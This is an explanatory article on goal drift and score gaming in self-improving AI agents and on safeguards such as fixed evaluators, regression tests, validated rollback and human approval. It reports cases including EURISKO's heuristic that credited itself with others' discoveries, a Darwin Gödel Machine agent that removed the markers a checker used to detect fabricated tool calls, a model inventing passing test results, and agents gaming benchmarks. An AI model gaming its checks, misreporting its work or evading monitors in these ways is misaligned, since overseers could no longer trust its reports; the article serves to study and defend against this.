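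A selection score can suit one goal but not another. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes how his program designed fleets for a science-fiction war game, keeping the designs that won simulated battles. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough crew. This trick would be useless to a real navy, but Lenat wanted to win a tournament, and his fleet won it in 1981. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes, but EURISKO found others and won again in 1982.

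Even a time limit can make a score misleading. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) compares the number of tasks a program solves before a deadline with the number it would solve if allowed to finish. It proves that a series of updates can raise the first number from 0 to k while the second falls from 2k to k. With k = 10, for example, a program might begin by solving 20 tasks, all too slowly to count. If each update makes one solution fast enough to count and breaks another, the score rises every time, but after ten updates the program solves only ten tasks. The paper recommends keeping the short deadline for speed and occasionally repeating the tests with a longer one.

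### Testing more candidates

A company that distrusts its score might hope to compensate by testing more versions. This can make the problem worse.

A version's closing rate is the share of tickets it solves plus the share it closes without solving. In a mild case, these two shares might vary independently from version to version, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 percentage points. If the engineers test ten versions and keep the one with the highest closing rate, its rate will on average be 7.7 points above a typical version's, but only 2.8 of those points come from solved problems. With 1,000 versions, the average gain is 16.2 points, of which 5.8 come from solved problems. Customers are better off for the extra testing, but the gain from tickets closed without being solved has also grown, from 4.9 points to 10.4.

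Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists it alongside their extremal, causal and adversarial forms. In the extremal form, the relationship between score and goal holds for ordinary versions but not for those with the highest scores, and then more testing can do harm.

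Suppose 99 versions in 100 solve 70% of problems and close 72% of tickets. The remaining one has found the trick of closing tickets after an hour's silence. It closes 95% and solves 40%. The trick wins whenever it turns up, and a longer search is more likely to turn it up:

| Versions tested | Chance that at least one uses the trick | Average closing rate of the winner | Average share it solves |
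| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 74% | 67% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 51% |
| 500 | 99% | 95% | 40% |

Leo Gao and colleagues measured a similar pattern in 2022, in an experiment that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. For the score, they used a reward model, a program trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They used a separate "gold" model in place of the true objective. As they optimised harder, the gold rating rose, peaked and then fell, while the score kept rising. The shape of the curve depended on the optimisation method. Because the gold model was synthetic, they always knew the true value. A company that had such a measure would select on it instead of the score.

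The most direct recent figures on coding agents come from an earlier study that *SpecBench* (2026) reprints in an appendix. Agents repeatedly revised code to raise a score that was easy to compute, and the researchers then evaluated the result more realistically. On KernelBench, where the task is to speed up small programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised that score without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share also grew with longer searches, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

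These agents were improving other programs, so the study is evidence about selection loops in general and only indirectly about self-modification. It also counts how often there was no real gain, which may mean harmless wasted effort or a serious loss.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend in agents that do rewrite themselves. The researchers selected successive versions of an agent called AIDE by a numerical grade, which they kept separate from the feedback an agent used while working on a task. They then tested the agents on graphics-processor tasks that they had not used for selection. The starting agent raised its measured performance without a matching real improvement in 55% of 38 test cases. Two of its descendants, numbered 47 and 85, did so in 39% and 32% of cases, and a version designed by people did so in 39%.

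So cheating doesn't have to increase as agents improve themselves. The separate grade is a plausible reason, though the paper's results don't show which rewrites made the difference, and the gap between 39% and 32% is only about three cases. The grade didn't measure honesty and nobody had selected for it, so cheating could presumably have increased instead.

Results from the Darwin Gödel Machine also suggest that a score can reflect real skill. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and tested it on Polyglot, which had not influenced its selection. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent and nearly as many as the best agent evolved on Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent. But both benchmarks test coding, and neither would reveal that an agent writes working code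 with security holes.

### EURISKO's rule that took the credit

In the cases so far, the score was a poor measure of the goal, but nobody had tampered with it. If the system can change its own score, even a good measure may become meaningless.

EURISKO stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation is often useful, try to generalise it", in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could examine and rewrite one another. Each concept, including each heuristic, had a usefulness rating called Worth, from 0 to 1,000. The program lowered the Worth of concepts that wasted computing time and raised it for those that produced fruitful results. When several heuristics applied to a task, the order in which they ran depended partly on their Worth, with higher ratings favoured.

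One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote for itself, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but when they read the rule they could not see what was so good about it. They eventually found the cause by watching the rule closely as the program ran.

H59 was a short piece of code that could not represent the idea of cheating. The program changed rules and kept those with high Worth, and a rule could easily get high Worth by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. In Baum's later market system, H59 would have had to buy a stake in a discovery before profiting from it.

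People caught H59 because its rating was implausibly high. A rule that credited itself with one discovery in ten might have reached a Worth of 700 and gone unnoticed. Lenat did check the program's work often, pruning its heuristics about every 12 hours of machine time during the fleet-design runs. He estimated his own share of the tournament victory at 60%.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to stop because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify. Lin and colleagues call the same weakness in today's self-evolving agents "optimizer-optimizee collapse", because a safety check that the agent can rewrite becomes another thing for the search to optimise.

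### The agent that removed the markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its scoring code outside the agents, but one agent still circumvented it. This happened in a side experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six software tests had passed and described what each had checked, although it had not run any of them.

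To detect such false reports, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers around the record of every real tool call. These records appeared in the model's conversation, and the model imitated them, markers included, when it invented a call. A checking program then searched the model's own text for markers, which meant that the model had made something up.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and scored from 0 to 2 on each. It could earn up to 1 point for avoiding false reports and, if it made none, up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks. Apart from this score and the smaller number of tasks, the search worked as it had in the main experiments, and it ran for 150 rounds.

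Agent 96 reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried various remedies, such as deleting a reported tool call from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The archive, which keeps the code change behind each agent, shows that the last change leading to agent 114 replaced the markers with a different way of recording tool calls. The model no longer had markers to imitate, so the checking program found none, and the false reports continued undetected.

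The instructions had told the agent not to change the markers. But the researchers had hidden the checking program from it, so it could not have read how the score worked. According to a comment in the new code, it uses a structured format instead of text markers, a change that a programmer might make for innocent reasons. The published change therefore doesn't show whether the agent was trying to defeat the check. The selection loop ranks a score of 2.0 above 1.67 regardless of what the agent intended.

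Zhang and colleagues report that agents exploited the score less often when the checking program was hidden from them, but hiding it did not eliminate the problem.

The checking program never changed, but it relied on evidence produced by the agent's own code, so changing that evidence was enough to change the result. Similarly, an agent in the customer-service company that can't edit the ticket counter may still be able to raise the count by splitting one complaint into three tickets and closing them all.

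### A score that the agent outgrows

Some scores work well at first and fail later, even though nobody has changed them. Suppose the company stops counting closed tickets and instead asks each customer whether the agent solved their problem. Version A solves 70% of problems and 71% of its customers say yes, so the survey seems almost perfect.

Years later, the engineers test version C, which has a much more capable base model. It solves only 64% of problems, but it writes so persuasively that it convinces half of the remaining customers that an incorrect charge was correct or that a fault was normal. The survey gives it 64 + 18 = 82%, and the loop installs it. The survey hasn't changed, but it worked before because no earlier version could convince a customer that a real problem wasn't one.

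The survey's weakness was there from the start, so it was arguably always a poor score. But the engineers would not have found the weakness by reading a few hundred of version A's conversations, which would have confirmed that the survey was accurate. The same check on version B would have exposed the trouble with closed tickets straight away.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar sequence in the training of language models. Early in training, answers with high scores are better. As training continues, the model produces answers unlike the ones people used to develop the score, and superficial features begin to determine how answers are scored.

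*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* reports a 2022 finding by Pan and colleagues that more capable agents were better at exploiting flawed rewards. The measured reward went up while the true reward went down. At a certain level of capability the true reward dropped sharply, so a company could check its survey against every version up to that threshold and get no warning of what the next one would do. These experiments used reinforcement learning with misspecified rewards, so they don't show where such a threshold would lie for an agent that rewrites its own components.

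### What a fixed judge can prevent

Goertzel's proposal to keep the goal evaluator fixed is a good defense against tampering. Lenat did essentially the same when he protected part of EURISKO. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. But agent 114 shows that protecting the evaluator alone isn't enough. The agent could not have made this particular edit if the code that wrote the markers had also been out of its reach. For the company, the equivalent protection would be to take evidence of a refund from the bank's records instead of the agent's own report.

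Keeping the evaluator fixed does not correct a score that was poor to begin with. If the score is the number of closed tickets, version B would win every time, even if nothing could tamper with the count. Goertzel's conjecture does not cover this case because it assumes that the evaluator works correctly, which is in doubt here. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator, whatever the agents intend. It also cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must put too little effort into the qualities those measurements omit. If the company measures only speed and closing rate, it should expect accuracy to suffer.

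An agent can outgrow its score partly because the agent improves while the evaluator stays fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports test results for the system mentioned earlier, whose reviewer evolves together with its coding agent. The resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. This is decent evidence that a changing score can guide a search better than a constant one.

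The researchers could tell that the coding agent had improved because they had held-out tests, so their result is not evidence that a changing score can work without an independent standard. In a separate experiment on mathematical proofs, they anchored the evolving grader to human marks on Olympiad solutions. Without such an anchor, a reviewer and an agent could both drift toward something nobody wanted, such as long and confident explanations.

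The company's anchor would have to be people reading conversations, which is the expense it was trying to avoid, but they wouldn't need to read many. If reviewers judged 200 conversations from each version correctly, version A would come out ahead of version B about 98% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping expert judgements of this kind and checking whether the automatic score still agrees with them. The survey and the reviewers would differ by about one point for version A and by 18 for version C, unless version C could persuade the reviewers too.

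## Whether small errors add up over many replacements

An agent that keeps improving itself may replace its components thousands of times, so a check that catches almost every harmful replacement may still miss one. Suppose each replacement has the same independent chance p of changing the agent's goal unnoticed. The probability that the goal survives n replacements is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of an unnoticed change in each replacement | Goal survives 50 replacements | 500 replacements | 1,000 replacements |
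| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.95% | 99.5% | 99% |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same calculation about methods for aligning AI with what people want. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he warns that the accuracy of a method that starts at 99.9% would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

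Nobody knows which row of the table applies to a real agent. To be 95% confident that the risk per replacement is below 0.1%, engineers would have to watch about 3,000 replacements without seeing a change of goal. For 0.001%, they would need about 300,000. They would also need a way to detect the changes that their ordinary checks miss.

### Why the risks may not be independent

The customer-service company's 100 test cases include no cancellations, and that gap affects every replacement the company tests. Suppose one company in 100 has a gap that gives each replacement a 10% chance of changing the goal, and the other 99 companies face no risk. The average risk for a first replacement is 0.1%. If every company faced that 0.1% risk at each replacement, the goal would survive 1,000 replacements at about 37% of them. In this example it survives at 99% of them, and at the company with the gap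 it almost certainly changes within the first 50 replacements.

The risk can also rise as the agent changes. One replacement might slightly weaken the check on the next, for example by making the agent's records less complete. If the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by a hundredth of its current value with each replacement, the chance of surviving 300 replacements is 15%, compared with 74% if the risk stays at 0.1%.

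The calculation also treats every change of goal as complete and permanent, but a change might be slight, and a later one might partly reverse it. Suppose each of 1,000 replacements shifts the goal by 0.001, on a scale where a total shift of 1 amounts to a different goal. If all the shifts go the same way, they add up to 1. If their directions are random, the typical total is about 0.03, because the total grows with the square root of the number of shifts. A selection score that favours keeping customers subscribed pushes the goal the same way in every round, so its errors should add up much faster than random faults.

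### Agents that choose imperfectly

A perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its current utility function loses nothing by modifying itself, as the theorem about realistic agents showed. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep the same model but give the agent small imperfections. They measure misalignment at a given step as the value the agent stands to lose from then on, judged by the correct goal. With discount factor γ, the most an agent can gain is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

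They define four kinds of imperfect agent, where ε is a small number:

- An ε-optimiser sometimes makes slightly poor choices. The expected value of what it does is at most ε below the best it could have achieved.
- An ε-misaligned agent has a slightly wrong utility function, which scores each step at most ε too high or too low.
- An ε-ignorant agent has slightly wrong beliefs. The probability it gives to any set of possible next observations is off by at most ε.
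- An impatient agent uses a discount factor that is too low, so it gives too little weight to the future.

Misalignment can grow over time only when the agent optimises imperfectly. The proof is short. Suppose an agent starts as an ε-optimiser, and by step t its modifications have made it so bad that it will lose an amount δ from then on. Seen from the first step, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent's original plan, including all its later modifications, was within ε of the best possible, so γ^(t−1) × δ can't be more than ε. This gives

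δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1)

The limit on the loss grows exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could gain. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it grows like this:

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step on, out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

Suppose the customer-service agent installs a new policy after every message. The first 66 policies solve every problem, and all the policies after that solve none. Measured from the first message, this plan loses less than 0.01, so it is good enough for an ε-optimiser. Tětek and colleagues use a similar series of policies to prove that an agent can lose almost as much as their limit allows.

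The other three kinds of agent choose perfectly according to what they know, so they never install a version that is worse by their own standards. If such an agent's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most 0.1, it loses at most 0.2, because it might overrate the policy it picks by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1. With γ = 0.9, a utility function that is off by 0.01 at each step leads to the same limit of 0.2, while beliefs that are off by 0.01 lead to a loss of at most 1.65. Both limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, however often the agent has modified itself.

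A loss that doesn't grow may still be large. Suppose an impatient agent uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9 when the correct value is 0.99, and must choose between solving the first seven messages and solving all the later ones. It chooses the first seven because it values them at 5.2 and the rest at 4.8. With the correct discount factor, the first seven are worth 6.8 and the rest 93.2. The agent would make this mistake even if it could not modify itself.

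The growing loss would not matter if people cared as little about step 67 as the discount factor implies. But Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to use discounting because planning for the distant future takes too much computing, and in that case the loss matters a good deal.

Real agents probably have all four imperfections, and the paper proves that an agent with a mixture of them can deteriorate exponentially if the mixture includes imperfect optimisation. This is a worst case. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, with nobody outside to correct it, and the paper doesn't claim that every such agent would do this badly. It is also unclear whether an agent aware of its own imperfection would be more cautious about modifying itself, since its reasoning about that would be imperfect too.

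The result is also weaker evidence that small errors add up than it first appears. In the example, 66 faultless policies come before a useless one. The loss can be so large because step 67 has almost no weight in the original plan, and a fresh check at that step would reveal the problem immediately. Another result in the paper supports restoring the original agent. Wherever that agent's choices would still be within ε of the best, restoring it loses at most ε and may gain far more.

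### Goals that settle down

Errors need not accumulate if something keeps reducing them. Goertzel uses this idea in his 2024 metagoals, the goals about managing goals that he proposed in place of fixed parts. His metagoal for goal stability tells a system to modify itself so that

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

Here G(t) is the system's goal at time t, N is a fixed interval, d measures how different two goals are, and c is a number below 1. The condition requires each change of goal to be smaller than the previous one by at least a fixed proportion. Mathematicians call a process that shrinks distances this way a contraction.

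If the first change is 0.1 and c is 0.8, the later changes are at most 0.08, 0.064 and so on, and the total, including the first change, is at most 0.5. The goal therefore settles, but it may end up as far as 0.5 from where it started. If the changes are as large as the condition allows, about half of that movement happens in the first three intervals.

Goertzel expects the goal to keep fluctuating slightly around a resting point, because random events will keep disturbing it. Suppose that in each interval the system keeps 80% of its deviation from that point, and new disturbances add at most 0.01. Starting from zero, the deviation is at most 0.01 after one interval, 0.018 after two and 0.0244 after three. It always stays below 0.05, because at 0.05 the system would remove 0.01 per interval, as much as the disturbances can add. If the system kept 100% of the deviation instead, the deviation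 could reach 10 after 1,000 intervals.

The condition compares each goal only with the one before it, so it solves the problem of accumulating errors only if the resting point happens to be the original goal. Suppose one copy of the customer-service agent is settling on solving problems and another on keeping customers subscribed. Both satisfy the metagoal as long as their changes keep shrinking, even though one has drifted from the original goal.

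Goertzel also argues that the whole system should approach one particular pattern of behaviour from any starting point. The goal would then be stable, but the system would end up with the same pattern whatever goal its designers gave it. He lists seven ways the argument could fail, including the possibility that there are several resting points. The system might also spend too little effort on the metagoal, or use a measure d that misses important differences. For example, a measure that compared only written instructions would show no difference between the agent with its old planner and the agent with planner 4.

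More flexible versions also let the system change the metagoal and the measure d, provided those changes shrink too. The system uses the old measure to judge a new one.

Other metagoals let the goal keep changing but limit how fast it changes. In one version, the goal may move by at most k in each interval. With k = 0.01, it could still move by 10 over 1,000 intervals. This gives people time to notice a change and object, but it doesn't limit the total change.

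To stay within the limit, the system would search through modifications, perhaps by simulating altered versions of itself. Goertzel thinks this approach suits systems with far more computing power than today's. He also argues that it would encourage a system to remain simple enough to understand itself, since otherwise the search would fail.

He suggests that a system might combine these approaches, keeping its goals fixed when it is uncertain and letting them change if it keeps failing to achieve them. If its survival or growth seemed impossible under either approach, it could abandon both. That exception seems dangerous for goal stability because it removes the protection when the pressure to change the goal is likely to be strongest.

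Goertzel describes his proofs as rough sketches. In 2020 he tentatively concluded that if a system repeatedly replaces its goal with an improved version, goals late in the series might barely differ from one another. But he knew of no reason to expect a system that starts with human-like goals to avoid radical drift before reaching that point.

### Copying a goal exactly

A system that keeps an exact copy of its original goal can return to that copy if errors build up. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed goals, and institutions that pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument starts with digital error correction, which uses extra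 data to detect and repair damage.

The simplest method is to store three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular bit wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

A majority vote among three independent copies cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%, and a vote among five would cut it to about 0.001%. After each vote, the system repairs any copy that disagrees with the majority, so damage doesn't build up. In the example at the start of this section, the same three-copy vote would reduce a 0.1% risk to about 0.0003% and raise the chance of surviving 1,000 replacements from 37% to 99.7%.

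More efficient codes can make errors in a long message as rare as anyone wants while lengthening the message by only a constant factor. Computers can protect calculations too, by splitting a calculation into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware, and passing on the most common result. The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a calculation with a trillion operations needs roughly twice as many repetitions as one with a million.

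These methods require discrete data. A system can restore a damaged bit to exactly 0 or 1, but it may not recognise a slight shift in a continuous quantity as an error. The errors also have to be independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its data at once, so Forethought recommends keeping copies in many places far from each other.

Independence is much harder to achieve when the error is a bad judgement about a component. If three copies of the selection loop tested planner 4 on the same 100 cases, all three would accept it. Voting removes random faults but can't correct a mistake that all the voters share. Keeping an exact copy of the goal also doesn't address Ellen and Landry's claim that selection outpaces correction in the rest of the system.

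### Interpreting the goal in new circumstances

Even a perfectly preserved instruction may lead an agent to behave differently as circumstances change. Forethought points out that error correction ensures a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but can't prevent a correctly run program from causing unwanted changes. An AI system has to learn new facts and ways of working. If its goal isn't cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, this learning may alter the goal. The concepts in the goal may also change meaning.

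Suppose the instruction "Solve the customer's problem" is still intact after 20 years, but the company now sells family subscriptions. A mother asks the agent to cancel her subscription, and her son, who also uses it, asks to keep it. All the stored copies of the instruction are identical, but the agent can't tell from them which person is the customer.

The proposed solution is to preserve a judge as well as the words. The judge could be an AI system that has discussed many difficult cases with the people who set the goal, or a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. When an unclear or important case arises, the institution would do the following:

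1. It starts several fresh copies of the original judge, which have had no chance to drift.
2. It tells them only what they need to know to decide the case.
3. It gives each copy a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies advise on how to inform the others.
4. The copies compare their conclusions and discuss any disagreement.

If every copy would let the mother leave and the son take over the subscription, the agent can do that. If a copy's answer depends on whose message it reads first, either the goal doesn't settle the case or the summaries have influenced the judgement. A cautious institution would then choose a safe option that is perhaps not the best, such as suspending payments until a person decides.

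The systems that do the daily work still have to learn. Forethought suggests resetting them often to a well-tested state. Where a task needs long experience, systems with less exposure to the task would supervise the experienced one. They might not understand every action, but they could stop catastrophic ones. They would also test the experienced system in simulated situations, especially high-stakes ones. Some situations are too long or complicated to simulate, and a system could recognise these and behave badly only in them. Its supervisors would therefore also use tools that examine its internal workings.

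Copying errors wouldn't accumulate if engineers copied the goal from the original into every new version. When each version gets its goal from the one before, version 1,000 depends on 1,000 successive copies. If each copy has a 0.1% risk of changing the goal, version 1,000 has a 37% chance of having the right one. With a goal copied directly from the original, it would have a 99.9% chance. But the engineers would have to copy the goal without also bringing back the old planner and memory, which is difficult if the goal isn't contained in one component.

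A separate judge avoids this difficulty, but it has to understand what the newer system is doing. If version 1,000 is far more capable than the judge and supplies the judge's evidence, it might persuade every copy of the judge, as version C persuaded customers that their problems weren't real. Forethought suggests making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers and using many testers to check each decision. An institution could also avoid the problem by never improving its AI.

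The authors consider the argument about storage solid. They are less certain that drift can be prevented, because they can't identify and rule out every possible source of it, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could stop technological progress, and even philosophical enquiry, to avoid situations that its original goal did not cover.

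Their argument also depends on people first learning how to align AI of roughly human ability. They expect this to be easier for an institution with no serious rivals, because it could run slow and expensive checks. A company that replaces its agent's planner every week to keep up with competitors could run far fewer of them, and it can't stop improving the agent without losing customers.

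## Safeguards against goal drift and the evidence for them

A company that has to keep improving its agent can still control how it adds each new component and what happens if the component turns out to be harmful. Engineers could combine the safeguards below with statistical gates, fixed evaluators or metagoals. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards and only proposed others.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Evidence |
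| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed goal hierarchy | Edits to the written goal | Design only |
| Tests of old behaviour on every new version | Lost behaviour that someone thought to test | Tested on programs that check permissions |
| Stored versions with rollback | Faults that come to light after release | Tested on programs that check permissions |
| Limits on the size or speed of a change | Faults that show early, while few copies have them | Conjecture |
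| Human approval for chosen components | Changes that look wrong to a reviewer | Design only |
| Safety retraining | Caution lost when the weights change | One small test |
| Warnings in the agent's instructions | Too much trust in memories, tools or drafts | Several before-and-after tests |
| Screening of saved skills | Unsafe procedures that the agent would reuse | Comparison on one agent |

### Signing the goal

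*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (July 2026) describes a design that arranges an agent's goals in five layers.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Safety rules that never change | Never charge customers for something they didn't agree to |
| 1 | Founding mission | Solve customers' problems |
| 2 | The owner's goal | Handle subscriptions and refunds for this company |
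| 3 | An improvement objective drawn from experience | Solve billing problems in fewer messages |
| 4 | The current task | Explain this invoice |

A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. The agent may adopt a new improvement objective on its own only if the objective stays within the higher goals, adds no permissions, has a measurable result and a limit on time or budget, and is reversible. The owner must approve any change to the mission, the privacy policy, the intended users, the agent's autonomy or its effect on the outside world.

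The goals carry a digital signature, a code computed from their text with a secret key. If the agent changes a word of its mission, the text no longer matches the code. This check takes almost no computation, but it would not catch planner 4, which obstructs cancellations without changing the text of any layer.

The rule about narrowing also has a gap. "Solve the problems of customers who want to stay" is narrower than "solve customers' problems" and doesn't contradict it, but an agent with that objective would neglect everyone who wants to cancel. The owner would also need a rule requiring the lower layers together to cover the whole mission. The paper reports no implementation, so nobody knows how often an agent would propose objectives like this or how reliably a checker would reject them.

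### Repeating old tests

A regression test repeats a task that an earlier version handled correctly. If the company's tests had included 50 cancellation requests, planner 4 would have failed them. The July 2026 design adds real failures to a rotating set of regression tests and hides another set from the agent.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) applies the idea to memory. An agent may save a lesson only after tests show whether the lesson helps on its intended tasks, whether it fails in cases chosen to refute it, and whether the agent can still do what it did before.

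Task scores are a poor substitute for these tests. In the personal-assistant experiments by Das and colleagues, agents that revised a component completed more tasks than their unrevised copies in all but one of the nine combinations of model and component. A loop that selected revisions only by completed tasks would have kept nearly all of them. Yet the revised agents failed between 18.8% and 70.0% of the safety tests, depending on the combination, although a search program had chosen those tests to expose failures.

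Regression tests built from a random sample of old messages cover common behaviour but easily miss rare behaviour. If one message in 200 involves a particular kind of request, a random set of 100 messages has a 61% chance of containing none. Regression tests also preserve old mistakes. If the old agent wrongly refused some refunds and the engineers recorded its replies as correct, a new agent that granted those refunds would fail the tests.

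Statistical tests can make the comparison stricter. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit only when its wins reliably outnumber its losses. This lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 settings, for example from 42.8% to 0% on the OfficeQA benchmark. A test that rejected every edit would also reach 0%, so the figure means little without a measure of the improvements that were accepted.

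### Deciding what runs after a failed test

Finding a fault doesn't by itself stop the faulty version from running. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on this point because it compares several rules on the same self-improving programs.

Each program checked whether an action was permitted, such as whether a user had consented to a publication. The original version looked up the permission before every action, which was correct but inefficient. Language models then repeatedly rewrote the program to make it more efficient. One change was to store the result and look up the permission again only when a version number changed. The resulting programs passed every test.

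After four rounds, the researchers changed the environment so that permission could also depend on a grant held elsewhere. Someone could now withdraw permission without changing the version number. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 began to act without permission, while the original program stayed correct in every case. The researchers then added the new rule to the tests.

They ran further experiments to find out which decisions end the unsafe behaviour:

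| Decision | One rule | The alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which scores rank the stored programs? | Old scores: 22 of 48 searches end with an unsafe program | Scores from the current tests: 0 of 48 |
| What runs if the current program and all the new ones fail? | The current program: safe in 0 of 14 cases | The original program: safe in 14 of 14 |
| Which program does the model edit next? | The failed one: 14 of 42 still unsafe after six rounds | The original: 1 of 42 |

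Every archive affected by old scores already contained a correct program, but the search relied on scores from before the rule changed and ranked it below the unsafe one. Some of these searches used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating the archive, so the problem isn't limited to an artificial setup. An archive protects a goal only if engineers retest its programs when conditions change.

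The same applies to rollback, the return to a stored version. Some programs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones, so the most recent version with a good record wasn't always safe to restore. The researchers' "validated rollback" picks a stored version that passes the current tests and pauses the system if there is none. In one experiment, a rule change invalidated every stored program, and only a pause could prevent unauthorised actions until the model wrote a correct program.

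These safeguards still allowed the programs to improve. Across 288 starting conditions, programs that went through full testing or validated rollback were all correct after twelve rounds, and on average used at least 43% fewer resources to run than the originals. That saving excludes testing, which can use more resources than it saves if a program is in use only briefly.

New combinations of events still exposed gaps in the tests. Of the 48 searches that used current scores, only 43 ended with fully correct programs, and three ended with programs that acted without permission in these combinations.

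The experiment also had advantages that the customer-service company lacks. The original programs were correct, and there is a definite answer to whether an action has permission. The results are strong evidence for using these methods to prevent unauthorised refunds, but much weaker evidence that the methods would detect a planner that tends to keep customers subscribed.

Removing a harmful component may not undo its effects. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a signature-based gate for quarantining bad skills stops agents from retrieving such a skill again but doesn't repair anything they have already built from it. Engineers therefore need a lineage, a record of which version came from which. The survey also recommends repeating the tests after later updates, comparing the results with a recorded baseline, and checking that deleted material is gone.

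### Limiting each change

Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, conjectures that a property is easier to preserve if the system changes gradually. A new version that differs only slightly from the old one is unlikely to have an overwhelming advantage over it, and people can reason about the difference more easily.

He suggests running a new component slowly at first, so the rest of the system has time to react, and speeding it up as confidence grows. Another method is to install the component in a few copies of the system before spreading it further, while some copies of older generations keep running unchanged. Suppose the company has 1,000 copies of its agent, each handling 100 messages a day, and a fifth of the messages are requests to cancel. Planner 4 would obstruct 20,000 customers a day if every copy had it, but only 200 if ten copies did.

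This safeguard causes delay, and it helps only if someone notices the fault while few copies have it. Bukatin presents his text as a sketch of future research and reports no tests. He also warns that once a system smarter than its predecessors is running, it may be too late to discover that it has the wrong properties.

Small changes can have large effects. In the saved-skill experiments by Mao and colleagues, agents with no malicious tasks in their history caused harm in 16.0% of the harmless tasks in a new session. The rate rose to 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine. A rule limiting each update to three such tasks would therefore have allowed most of this increase.

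Engineers could limit the change in behaviour instead. *SAHOO* (2026) measures how far a system's responses have shifted and uses a calibration phase to set how much drift to allow. Limiting how much each version differs from its parent doesn't limit the total drift, just as the metagoal that limits each change of goal doesn't. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the total, but it would also flag improvements that the company wanted.

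### Asking a person

The July 2026 design requires human approval for changes to permissions, network access, persistence, autonomy, model weights or live operations. A low-risk change that adds no authority can go ahead after automatic tests. A planner needs no new permissions, so a person will review planner 4 only if the company counts it as a change to live operations.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise a harmful change, as Lenat and his colleagues did when they read the code of EURISKO's credit-taking rule. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer. The average was 3.9 for agents without safeguards. This fits Lenat's experience but is only suggestive, since a model gave the ratings.

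People seem to do better with a record of what an agent has done. In the same study, three people judged 450 such records for harm and for whether the agent had finished its work, and any two of them agreed about 94% of the time. An approver needs similar records from a trial run. If the company's agent proposes 20 components a week and carefully reviewing the records for each takes four hours, the company needs two full-time employees for the reviews.

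A developer can also withhold an entire successor model. Suppose it cancels a release because the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The developer has caught one fault before release but doesn't know how many others the tests missed, and it may still use the model internally.

### Repairing an agent that has changed

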